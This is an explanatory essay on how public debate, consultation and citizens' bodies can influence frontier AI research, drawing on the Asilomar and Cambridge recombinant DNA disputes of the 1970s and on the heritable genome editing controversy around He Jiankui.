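# Public debate and stakeholder participation in governing advanced AI research and development

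## Why AI research is hard to oversee and what participation can mean

Public participation in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) means people outside the organisations that build AI systems trying to shape what those organisations do. It ranges from debate in newspapers and parliaments, through consultations and citizens' assemblies, to binding votes. Most of it concerns the uses of AI, such as hiring software or facial recognition. A narrower question is how far participation can steer or stop AI research, especially research on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work that produces them.

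Participants may have a lot of power over the people who make a decision, while those people have very little power over the research.

### Who builds advanced AI

A few American companies lead the field in late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. The strongest Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scores 47, with models from OpenAI and Google in between. Universities and states also train models, on a smaller scale. Swiss universities built Apertus on a public supercomputer in 2025, and a government-funded institute in Abu Dhabi makes the Falcon series. All of these are developers, meaning any company, university, state body or group that trains or substantially modifies AI models.

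Computing power is less widely spread than models are. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. China's domestic supply is small by comparison. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026. These figures have limits, because Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese totals and a company may put its data centres outside the country where it has its headquarters.

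Owning chips also differs from training frontier models on them. The big cloud companies rent some of their capacity to others and run their own products on the rest, and Epoch AI concludes that most AI computing power probably does not go to the frontier companies. Still, the training of large models is concentrated in the United States and China, which account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models, according to the writer Dror Poleg.

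Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers set during training that determine a model's behaviour, so others can download, run and modify the model without the developer's involvement. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far these models trail proprietary ones. For each major release, he counted the days between a publicly available proprietary model first matching its score and the weights becoming public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were published on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, 93 days had passed since a proprietary model first matched its score. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on that date.

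*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated that open models lag by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for public tests. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Three to nine months is a fair estimate from this evidence, and even nine months is short for the purpose of control.

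### Why the spread matters

A national parliament can forbid training runs on its own territory and penalise companies that do business there, but a developer that trains its models elsewhere and does no business in the country can carry on.

Developers can also move their work to other countries. Chinese companies without access to the best American chips have rented time on them in data centres elsewhere in Asia, as Tom's Hardware describes. The US Department of Commerce then tightened its rules on such rentals, and Zhipu AI, the developer of the GLM models, reportedly delayed its releases because it lacked chips. The tighter rules could reach these developers because so few suppliers make the hardware. This concentration gives governments more control than the spread of models alone would suggest.

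If the leading companies stopped, an open-weight competitor moving at its present speed would catch up in about three months, by Raschka's figures. Many in the industry believe that Chinese developers rely on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, though several of the Chinese companies deny it. If they do rely on it, a halt by the leaders would slow them too, and catching up would take longer. Either way, the leaders face a collective-action problem, because all might gain from restraint but each has reason not to restrain itself alone. Some writers model this as a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating benefits a player only if the others also cooperate.

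Nobody can recall published weights. A court could order Moonshot to take its files down and a hosting site could comply, but other people would still have copies, in this case lawfully. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the licence allows users to modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model, with extra conditions only for large commercial users. Moonshot had removed cybersecurity data from the training to limit misuse, which cut the model's score on a test of hacking skill from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The company could make that choice before release, but afterwards anyone with suitable data and hardware can try to train the skill back in.

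Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or some 1.4 terabytes compressed, which is too large for consumer machines, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. So only a company, a laboratory, a state or a well-funded group can run the model. Smaller models spread much more widely. According to Technically, Alibaba's Qwen family had passed a billion downloads by March 2026, and about 70 per cent of developers who made new models out of existing ones had started from Qwen.

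### Control, influence and legitimacy

Control over research is the ability to stop, delay or change work that a developer would prefer to continue. So a company that consults the public and then does what it had already planned has given up no control, even if the public agreed with the whole plan.

Influence is weaker and much more common. Participants can change what a developer or government does by informing, persuading or embarrassing it, but it remains free to ignore them. For example, four researchers from METR, a non-profit group that measures what AI systems can do, recently spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. They concluded that development there was moving, very roughly, twice as fast as in earlier years. Their access was unusually deep for outsiders, yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic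 in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and publish its main conclusions about risk, but it could not halt anything. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that outside evaluators get in at the discretion of the companies.

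Legitimacy is also distinct from control over research. A decision is legitimate when the people who live under it have good reason to accept it as rightly made, including those who would have decided otherwise. A fair process can make a rule legitimate even if the rule has little effect on research, and a government can control research without consulting anyone, for example through an export ban.

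### What each form of participation gives to participants

Comparisons of forms of participation usually start from the eight-rung ladder in Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which she based on American programmes for poor city neighbourhoods. The bottom two rungs are manipulation and therapy, in which officials set out to manage the participants, and Arnstein did not count them as participation. She called the next three rungs (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because people may learn things and voice opinions but have no follow-through, no "muscle". Even on the fifth rung, placation, citizens may advise while the powerholders keep the right to decide. The sixth rung, partnership, lets citizens negotiate and trade with the powerholders. On the top two, delegated power and citizen control, citizens hold most of the decision-making seats or full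 managerial power.

Open public debate has no fixed place on the ladder because no official has to receive its result. It works through voters, customers, employees and journalists, sometimes strongly but seldom on a timetable. Consultation is the fourth rung, where a decision-maker asks for views but keeps the decision. Usually anyone may reply, so the respondents are self-selected and may differ from the population. For example, a trade association can pay someone to write a forty-page response, while most residents will not write even a page.

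In a multistakeholder process, governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups work on a text or question in one forum. Each is a stakeholder, meaning a person or organisation with an interest in the decision. Whether this amounts to placation or partnership depends on who drafts the text and who adopts it. If a secretariat may rewrite the draft after the last meeting, the participants have only advised. If nothing passes without the participants' assent, they have real bargaining power, including any developers taking part.

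Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose members by lot to mirror a population, and the members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Drawing lots reduces self-selection but does not end it, because people can decline the invitation. It also does not oblige anyone to adopt the recommendations. President Emmanuel Macron promised in 2019 to pass on the proposals of a French climate assembly "without filter", but in 2020 he set aside three of the 149. An assembly's place on the ladder therefore depends on what its commissioner promises, and the promise is often political rather than legal. A binding vote ranks higher because it gives participants the decision itself, though they can generally only answer yes or no to a question somebody else has worded, and the decision applies only within one jurisdiction.

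Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder was a simplification, and *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* lists objections to citizen control, including cost, inefficiency and the danger that citizens gain control of a programme without the money to run it. In *The Snakes and Ladders of User Involvement* (2006), which is about health care, Jonathan Tritter and Alison McCallum objected that a single scale of power leaves out how people take part and what knowledge they bring. The political scientist Archon Fung argued in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance* (2006) that the ladder not only describes levels of participation but also implies that higher ones are better, which he thought was not always true. He preferred to ask separately who takes part, how they communicate and decide, and how much authority they have.

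With AI, citizens may gain power over an agency that does not itself control what is in dispute. Arnstein had less reason to raise this difficulty because the city agencies she wrote about controlled the disputed money and land, which made a seat on the board worth having. A citizens' board with full power over a national AI regulator would be at the top of her ladder but would still have no control over a developer abroad.

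### Too early, then too late

Even a decider with broad authority has to choose when to act. *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British technology policy scholar David Collingridge, explains why this is hard. While a technology is young, society can easily change its course but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the motor car. An early British royal commission thought the worst problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this, so he advised deciders to prefer options they could easily correct later. By that standard, publishing a powerful model's weights is a poor choice, and withholding them for six months is a better one because they can still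 be published afterward.

With AI, the gap between "too early" and "too late" may be narrow. METR tracks progress using time horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI agent succeeds with a given reliability, usually 50%. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and have clear criteria for success, so the horizon is a weaker guide to performance on messier work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly in public models and becoming harder to measure.

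METR found that an exponential curve fits the growth of time horizons much better than a straight line does, which means that horizons double at roughly regular intervals. If they doubled every four months, they would grow eightfold in a year. The doubling time seems less sensitive to errors than the individual horizons are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, while one kind of error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the trend holds, an assembly that takes a year from commission to report will base its advice on evidence about an earlier generation of systems.

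### What participation is good for, and where it fails

One argument for participation is that the risks and benefits of frontier AI affect people who never agreed to them, and that a few executives or officials have no right to decide such matters alone. This argument from legitimacy holds even if participation does not improve decisions.

Another reason to involve outsiders is that they know things experts don't. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, British officials told sheep farmers in Cumbria that restrictions on selling their animals would last about three weeks. The restrictions lasted for years, because the scientists had relied on a model of how radioactive caesium behaves in lowland clay, and the Cumbrian fells are acid peat. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that the farmers had knowledge of local soils and grazing that the official advice ignored. People who live with a system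 may also notice harms that its makers did not look for. Years before the Dutch government admitted the error, parents and their lawyers were protesting against false accusations of childcare-benefit fraud, some of which began with a risk-scoring algorithm.

Both examples concern effects that people could see around them. By contrast, AI companies hold the evidence about whether a model still in training will help someone design a pathogen. Participants can still say which risks they would accept and who should bear the burden of proof, but they cannot easily check whether a developer has met the standard unless they are given inspectors.

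Participation does not inherently favour restraint. A fairly chosen public may want medical advances or cheap services sooner, and vote to go ahead. People who use a public process to try to slow frontier research have to accept that it may decide against them. There is also a risk that a government or company will point to its consultation instead of adopting a rule, a form of the tokenism that critics also see in company-run exercises. These problems, along with limited reach and slow procedure, are reasons not to rely on participation as the main safeguard. They are weaker reasons to do without it, since rules that experts write behind closed doors face the same jurisdictional limits and the same pace of research.

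How much control an exercise gave its participants depends on the answers to five questions. Who took part, and were they self-selected? What decision was still open when they began? Did the decision-maker have to adopt the result, respond to it, or only receive it? Which developers did the decision apply to? What happened to the research afterwards, including any that moved elsewhere?

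## Recombinant DNA: the Asilomar conference and the Cambridge citizens' board, 1974 to 1977

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a stretch of DNA, the molecule that carries genes, out of one organism and join it to DNA from another. They used restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA only at particular sequences. One of these, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces it has cut can join. The combined molecule is called recombinant DNA. Researchers usually put it into a bacterium, which copies the foreign gene every time it divides.

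The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned an experiment that included putting genes from SV40 into these bacteria. SV40 is a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned him to object, because bacteria that escaped might carry tumour genes into people. Berg postponed that part of the work. Other biologists worried about making bacteria that resisted antibiotics or produced toxins. Nobody could say how likely these harms were, and the experiments that might have answered that question were the ones people feared.

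### The scientists' halt

In June 1973 biologists at a conference in New Hampshire heard that Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, two researchers in California, had joined pieces of DNA that carried resistance to two different antibiotics. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a committee on the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes the committee's only meeting, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. Berg recalled that Norton Zinder, a member, said that "if we had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments.

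They did so in July 1974, in a letter asking scientists throughout the world to voluntarily halt two types of experiment. Type I experiments would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. Type II experiments would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The committee asked colleagues only to "carefully weigh" joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA, a broader class of work. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of biomedical research, to draw up guidelines, and it proposed an international conference. Boyer and Cohen also signed the letter, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

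The committee could not enforce the halt and relied on the opinion of colleagues. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama replied with a 16-page memorandum pledging to stop his own Type I work, and he sent hundreds of copies to other laboratories. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, was annoyed because the journal *Nature* had dropped a word from the letter, which made it look like a ban on research he had been doing for years.

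### Asilomar

The conference met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg had chosen the 140 to 150 people who attended. About 90 were American, and most of the rest came from 12 other countries. Nearly all were molecular biologists and a few were lawyers, so the people writing the rules were largely those who would have to work under them. Sixteen journalists also came, on condition that they published nothing until the end. David Baltimore, an MIT virologist, told the participants at the start that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

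The participants decided to match the precautions for each experiment to its estimated hazard. Besides secure laboratories, they wanted what the biologist Sydney Brenner called biological containment, meaning the use of bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They ruled out a few experiments, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and cloning toxin genes.

On the third evening a panel of lawyers spoke. One told the scientists that the public and the government would insist on having a say. Another explained legal liability and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with final authority over their experiments. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish the job themselves. The prospect of outside control therefore helped them agree.

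On the last morning Brenner asked for a vote on the statement "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Berg recorded an overwhelming consensus. Four or five people voted against the full statement, among them James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter and now wanted fewer restrictions. Cohen objected that he could not support wording he had not seen. The scientists' pause had lasted a little over seven months.

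### The federal guidelines

The next day, a new NIH advisory committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The full guidelines appeared on 23 June 1976. Fredrickson was director of the NIH at the time, so his history of these events is well informed but hardly neutral.

The guidelines sorted experiments by two scales. The first was physical containment, from P1 to P4. P1 meant ordinary good practice at an open bench, and P2 added limits on who could enter during work. A P3 laboratory had controlled access, a biohazard sign on the door and lower air pressure inside, so that air flowed in, not out. At P4, workers passed through airlocks, changed their clothes and showered, and the laboratory treated its waste and air. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) defines P3 and P4 this way. The second scale ranked the host bacteria and the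 DNA that carried genes into them. For example, EK1 was a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and EK2 was a weakened system that should hardly survive outside the laboratory. Researchers could sometimes trade one kind of containment for the other.

The NIH enforced the guidelines through its grants, so a company spending its own money could ignore them. That mattered little in 1976, when most of the work took place in universities. But commercial applications soon made up 95 per cent or more of the technique's use, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the biotechnology industry around Boston (Scheffler, 2025). Congress considered bills to regulate private work but passed none.

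### Cambridge stops the riskier work

Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In February 1976 it used a local newspaper's classified advertisements to announce a public meeting about the renovation. It did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came. Harvard's biologists disagreed about the project, and some who opposed it invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to a university meeting. On 8 June the *Boston Phoenix*, a weekly paper, ran the story on its cover.

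The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had long quarrelled with Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. He called hearings, the first of which took place on 23 June, the day the NIH released its guidelines. In the recording presented in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Vellucci tells the university's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room were laypeople who did not know the abbreviations. He asked why the work should be done in one of the country's most densely populated cities rather than in a remote P4 laboratory. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that wanted a wider halt, complained that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers on both sides.

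At the second hearing, on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on work that needed P3 or P4 containment. It also asked for a review board.

Later accounts disagree about what the council stopped and for how long. Scheffler describes a three-month halt to all recombinant DNA work in the city, and *A Controversy On Tape* describes a six-month halt. Records from 1976 support a narrower halt. Science for the People protested that autumn that gene-splicing at the lower containment levels was continuing at Harvard and MIT, and the city manager, James Sullivan, asked the review board to study P3 work in particular.

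The dates explain why sources disagree about how long the halt lasted. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* recounts that the council voted for three months and later added another three, which would have ended the halt in early January 1977. But the newspaper's report at the time treated the halt as over only when the council passed its ordinance on 7 February. In practice, the halt therefore lasted seven months, one more than the council had voted for.

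The universities lost less than seven months of research to the halt. MIT's P3 laboratories were not ready until late December 1976, and Harvard's would not be finished until June 1977. The halt therefore delayed P3 work by about six weeks at MIT and did not delay it at Harvard, unless the dispute slowed construction.

### The citizens' board

Sullivan had to choose the members of the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, and he explained his choice in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists. The dispute had come to the city because scientists disagreed, and he thought it would be very hard to find knowledgeable ones without a settled view.

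So he invited nine residents, whom Cramer names in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*. They were the city's health commissioner, a former mayor who ran a business, a former councillor, a structural engineer, an infectious disease doctor, a public health nurse, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a member of a neighbourhood committee, and Sheldon Krimsky, a policy scholar at Tufts University. None did biological research. Sullivan picked people he considered suitable rather than a random sample of the city, and Krimsky's views were close to those of Science for the People. Still, neither side's campaign could fill the seats with its own supporters.

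The board had to decide whether P3 research in Cambridge might harm public health there, and to advise the health commissioner. It could ask Harvard and MIT for laboratory plans and reports from their safety committees, and could hire consultants if Sullivan agreed. Cramer reported that the members had two months, but they took more than four. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, then deliberated for 25 hours. They ran the proceedings much like a court and put the burden of proof on the scientists. Vellucci had demanded a 100 per cent guarantee, but the board required the scientists to show that the work was safe "beyond all reasonable doubt".

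The board sent the commissioner a unanimous report on 21 December 1976, recommending that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines and some extra conditions. It wrote that decisions about the risks and benefits should not be left to "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". It also maintained that its members had never considered in their deliberations whether the universities might lose money or researchers. George Wald, a Nobel prizewinner who opposed the research, told The Harvard Crimson that the board had educated itself very successfully. Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed.

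### The ordinance of February 1977

The council voted 9–0 to turn the recommendations into law. Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, reports that Vellucci first tried to ban the research and lost. He then voted for the ordinance and filed an affidavit recording his opposition to it. Ackermann, who had steered the proposals through, thought the research worthwhile and doubted that the city could stop it. She said that scientists who could not work in their laboratories would "do it in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town.

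The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines compulsory for "all recombinant DNA experiments" in the city, whoever paid for them. The NIH could impose conditions only on research it funded, but a Massachusetts city had a general legal power to prevent causes of sickness within its boundaries, at companies as well as universities. In the 1980s a consulting firm, Arthur D. Little, challenged a Cambridge rule against testing toxic chemicals. The state's highest court confirmed the breadth of the city's power, holding that federal law did not override stricter local health regulations.

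The ordinance also went beyond the guidelines in its content:

- Every P3 experiment had to use an EK2 host or a safer one, and the city banned anything that the NIH considered more hazardous than that combination allowed.
- Each institution had to write a safety manual, train its staff, and test its bacteria for purity and for resistance to common antibiotics.
- Institutions had to try to detect whether the organisms were escaping in their workers, including by monitoring gut bacteria, and had to report unusual illnesses.
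- Each institution's own safety committee had to include a technician and a community member whom the city's Health Policy Board had approved.

A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review every proposal and visit the laboratories. If the NIH later lowered the containment level its 1976 guidelines set for an experiment, the committee would still have to approve the work. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, which was trivial for Harvard, but the health commissioner could also close the facility.

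The review board would rank fairly low on Arnstein's ladder because it could only advise. Yet it influenced research more than many exercises that were more elaborate, because the council was willing to act on its advice and officials could enter and shut the laboratories, which were inside the city. Americans who vote on data centres today rely on the same kind of local power over a site.

### What happened to the research

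Some scientists found the ordinance a burden, although those with the right contacts could do experiments outside Cambridge that the city prohibited. Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that it forbade work that was legal under the NIH rules, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now." Until Harvard's laboratory opened, its biologists had to borrow bench space at MIT, at Cold Spring Harbor or further away. Walter Gilbert of Harvard feared that the rules would delay him, and took important gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, a British government laboratory for biological warfare research.

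In 1978 the city also repealed the whole ordinance by accident while passing another one, and the mistake came to light only when a company applied to move in. Harvard and MIT still had to follow the NIH rules because of their grants, but for a time a private firm in Cambridge would have faced neither the NIH rules nor the city's. By 1979 the Biohazards Committee had lost so many members that its chairman doubted it could enforce anything.

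The applicant was Biogen, a biotechnology company that Gilbert had co-founded. It could have gone elsewhere, as one investor suggested, but its American scientific advisers insisted on being near MIT or Harvard, and its managers found neighbouring towns without rules less predictable. Scheffler quotes an internal document that gave "the battle […] has been fought" as a reason for choosing Cambridge. Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but it resisted a full annual public review of its permit, which might have closed an expensive plant at any time. The council passed a revised ordinance 8–1 in April 1981, with Vellucci against. The Harvard Crimson reported that companies would have to share the cost of enforcement.

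The Genetics Institute, another young company, found it hard to predict how towns would respond. It first tried Somerville, where residents objected and the aldermen considered a ban. Then it tried Boston, where hundreds of people came to hearings and the city wrote its own ordinance. The company opened in Boston but moved to Cambridge in 1982. Vellucci told its chief executive privately, "I'm going to roast you", but said he wanted the company to come because it would bring taxes and jobs.

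Cambridge Day reported in June 2026 that 130 biotechnology companies held permits in the city. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the strict ordinance helped attract and keep the industry by giving companies settled rules. The Biogen papers support this, but they also show how much the company wanted to be near the universities, which would have drawn firms to Cambridge anyway. In California, Genentech and Cetus chose their sites partly to avoid local regulation, and the industry flourished there too. The safer conclusion is that strict rules did not drive the industry out, and that companies preferred a clear rule to a debate whose outcome they could not predict.

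### Safety and nothing else

Critics of Asilomar said the scientists had defined the problem too narrowly. Science for the People sent the participants an open letter asking them to give the public a part in the decision and to extend the halt until that was in place. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist who had taken part, said later in 1975 that the participants had not explicitly considered the wider social and ethical consequences, including the eventual engineering of human beings (Inf'OGM, 2025). Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, regrets the absence of Meselson, a campaigner against biological weapons, who could have explained how people might deliberately misuse the technique.

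Lewis (2009) replies that the organisers deliberately limited the discussion to safety and that the conference succeeded for this reason. Concern about safety had stopped the research, and evidence could in principle answer questions about it. This persuasively explains how 150 quarrelsome specialists reached agreement in three and a half days. It does not explain why only specialists should have taken part, and it leaves the ethical questions to another body, which the conference did nothing to create.

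Cambridge brought in the public without widening the agenda much. The review board wrote that the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering were beyond its remit, which Sullivan had confined to public health. In October 1976 an opinion piece in The Harvard Crimson (1976) had urged the board to call for a national debate on the ethics, and the city council to vote for moving all the research for several years to a single site such as Fort Detrick, a former biological warfare laboratory. But a city could more easily defend a rule about sewers and air pressure than one about whether people should alter living things at all. The residents did change whose safety was considered. The early arguments had been about laboratory workers and the world at large, and Vellucci made the council consider the people who lived near the laboratories.

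### The anniversaries and AI

Asilomar has become a standard precedent for scientists who want to restrain their own field, including the organisers of later summits on gene editing. For its fiftieth anniversary, in February 2025, historians and biologists gathered 300 people from six continents at the same site, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. The group was broader than in 1975, and one of the summit's themes was the use of AI in biotechnology. Participants wrote separate statements, or "entreaties", rather than trying to agree on one set of rules. Each entreaty needed at least 30 named supporters, and Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that 27 were published. The campaign website GMWatch still called the summit exclusive in its introduction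 to a report by Kosmehl (2025), *The new “Spirit of Asilomar”*. Kosmehl, who works for the campaign group Save Our Seeds, had attended on a grant.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites the 1975 Asilomar conference as evidence that scientists may accept prohibitions on research, such as the bans on cloning toxin genes and DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The scientists did accept those bans, but the bans covered only a few experiments, and the same scientists had just voted to resume the field's other work. The draft treaty would restrict research to keep AI capabilities from advancing, while the leading companies are trying to advance them. In 1975, a single agency also paid for much of the American research and could make the scientists' agreement a condition of funding within a day. Frontier AI has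 no such funder, because the leading companies pay for their own research.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses Asilomar to argue that regulation need not stop research, and points to decades of recombinant DNA work without a documented public health incident. The claim that research can continue under regulation is well supported, in Cambridge as much as anywhere. The safety record is harder to interpret, because there might have been few accidents even with weaker rules. By 1977 biologists had good reason to think that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily become dangerous.

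*Scientific slop*, an October 2026 paper about AI-generated errors in genomics, judges Asilomar much more harshly, as a rhetorical success but a practical failure. It argues that competition led scientists to abandon most of the restrictions within a decade, and that voluntary guidelines for AI have the same weakness. Competition was certainly strong, but new evidence about the hazards was also a reason to relax the rules. Some of the rules also survived. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), a later version of its ordinance, still required every company and university to hold a permit and banned work at the highest containment level.

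In June 2026, Cambridge residents marked the fiftieth anniversary of the hearings with a symposium and a play. Cambridge Day compared the hearings to a town hall meeting about AI that the city had held in 2025. Sam Lipson, who chairs the committee that grew out of the 1977 ordinance, advised officials facing such debates to start with the information and not to assume that people would rather not hear it. His committee can inspect any recombinant DNA laboratory in the city, but it has no comparable power over an AI model that a company trains in another state.

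## Heritable genome editing: a worldwide debate and a scientist who ignored it

Forty years after Asilomar, Paul Berg and David Baltimore, two biologists from the recombinant DNA dispute, joined a similar debate about editing the genes of human embryos. This time the scientists wanted agreement from the public as well as among themselves.

Most gene editing in medicine affects only the patient. If doctors edit the blood cells of someone with sickle-cell disease, the patient's children do not inherit the edit. Heritable editing changes an egg, a sperm or an early embryo. The resulting child can then carry the change in every cell, including those that produce eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit it too.

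The usual tool is CRISPR, which pairs a protein that cuts DNA with a short strand of RNA that guides it to a matching sequence. Cells often make mistakes when they mend the cut, and these mistakes can disable a gene. A laboratory can target a different gene by changing only the guide, whereas earlier tools usually required a new protein for each target. Fertility clinics already inject sperm into eggs and can inject the editing materials in much the same way. So a clinic with one competent molecular biologist could attempt heritable editing.

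Editing an embryo safely is much harder. CRISPR may cut in the wrong place or edit some of the embryo's cells and miss others. In *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy*, Nicol, Niemeyer and colleagues (2023) note that nobody can check an embryo for unwanted changes without destroying it.

### The 2015 summit

In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese national academies held a three-day summit in Washington. Baltimore chaired the organising committee, and Berg was one of its 12 members, ten of whom were scientists or doctors. The National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) gives the committee's closing statement, in which the members supported laboratory research, including on embryos, as long as nobody used the embryos to start a pregnancy. They said clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety issues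 and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". They found that no proposed use met these conditions.

The statement did not specify which society had to agree, how broad the consensus had to be or who would declare that it existed. It acknowledged that each nation had authority over its own territory, and called on the academies to create an ongoing forum that would include patients, disabled people, faith leaders and members of the public. The academies could publish advice and hold more meetings, but they had no power to inspect a clinic or withdraw a doctor's licence.

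The US Congress passed a law that month barring the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials that would start pregnancies with edited embryos, and it has renewed the ban in its annual spending laws.

Later expert statements required less public agreement. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria and, by Nicol and colleagues' account, after robust public discussion. The organisers of a second summit, in Hong Kong in November 2018, listed "attention to societal effects" among their criteria. A government can meet either condition while most of the public remains opposed, so neither gives the public the veto that "consensus" seemed to imply.

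### The experiment in Shenzhen

He Jiankui was a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. He had trained in the United States and returned to China in 2012 with a reported $6 million in start-up money from a city programme. *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (Cohen, 2019) reconstructs what he did next, partly from the recollections of his public relations adviser, Ryan Ferrell.

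The target was CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to infect immune cells. From 2017 the team recruited eight couples in which the husband had HIV controlled with drugs. Washing the sperm already prevented the father from passing on the virus, so the edit was meant to protect the child from infection later in life. Many specialists objected that there were simpler ways to do that. The parents were offered a package worth $40,000, including fertility treatment, care and allowances, according to *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs*.

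The team injected the CRISPR materials into the eggs right after the sperm. One embryo transfer failed, but by April 2018 a woman was pregnant, and she gave birth to twin girls that autumn. By He Jiankui's own account, one twin did not have the edit in both copies of the gene, so she would not be protected from HIV even if everything else had worked. A second woman was already pregnant when the news broke, and a third child was born later.

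Ferrell listed five dozen people outside the study who had known or suspected what was happening. Some had objected strongly. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor who had helped write the 2017 report, spent more than half an hour explaining to He Jiankui why the plan was wrong and assumed he had talked him out of it. The team had already tried to start a pregnancy. Craig Mello, a Nobel prizewinner who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, warned him about the risk to the child. When Mello heard of the pregnancy, he wrote that he would "rather not be kept in the loop". None of the five dozen made the experiment public. Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, reports that some of those who knew defended their silence by saying they had been unsure of He Jiankui's intentions.

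### Using the guidance as permission

He Jiankui knew the ethical guidance well. At a small meeting in California in January 2017, he said it would be "extremely irresponsible" to create gene-edited people before scientists had solved the safety problems. Five weeks later he applied to a Shenzhen hospital for ethical approval. Seven members of its ethics committee appeared to have signed the application, but the hospital later said that it suspected forgery and that the committee had never met to discuss the application.

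The night before the Hong Kong summit opened, the bioethicist Alta Charo asked him whether he understood the principles in the 2017 report and a similar British one. He replied, "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria."

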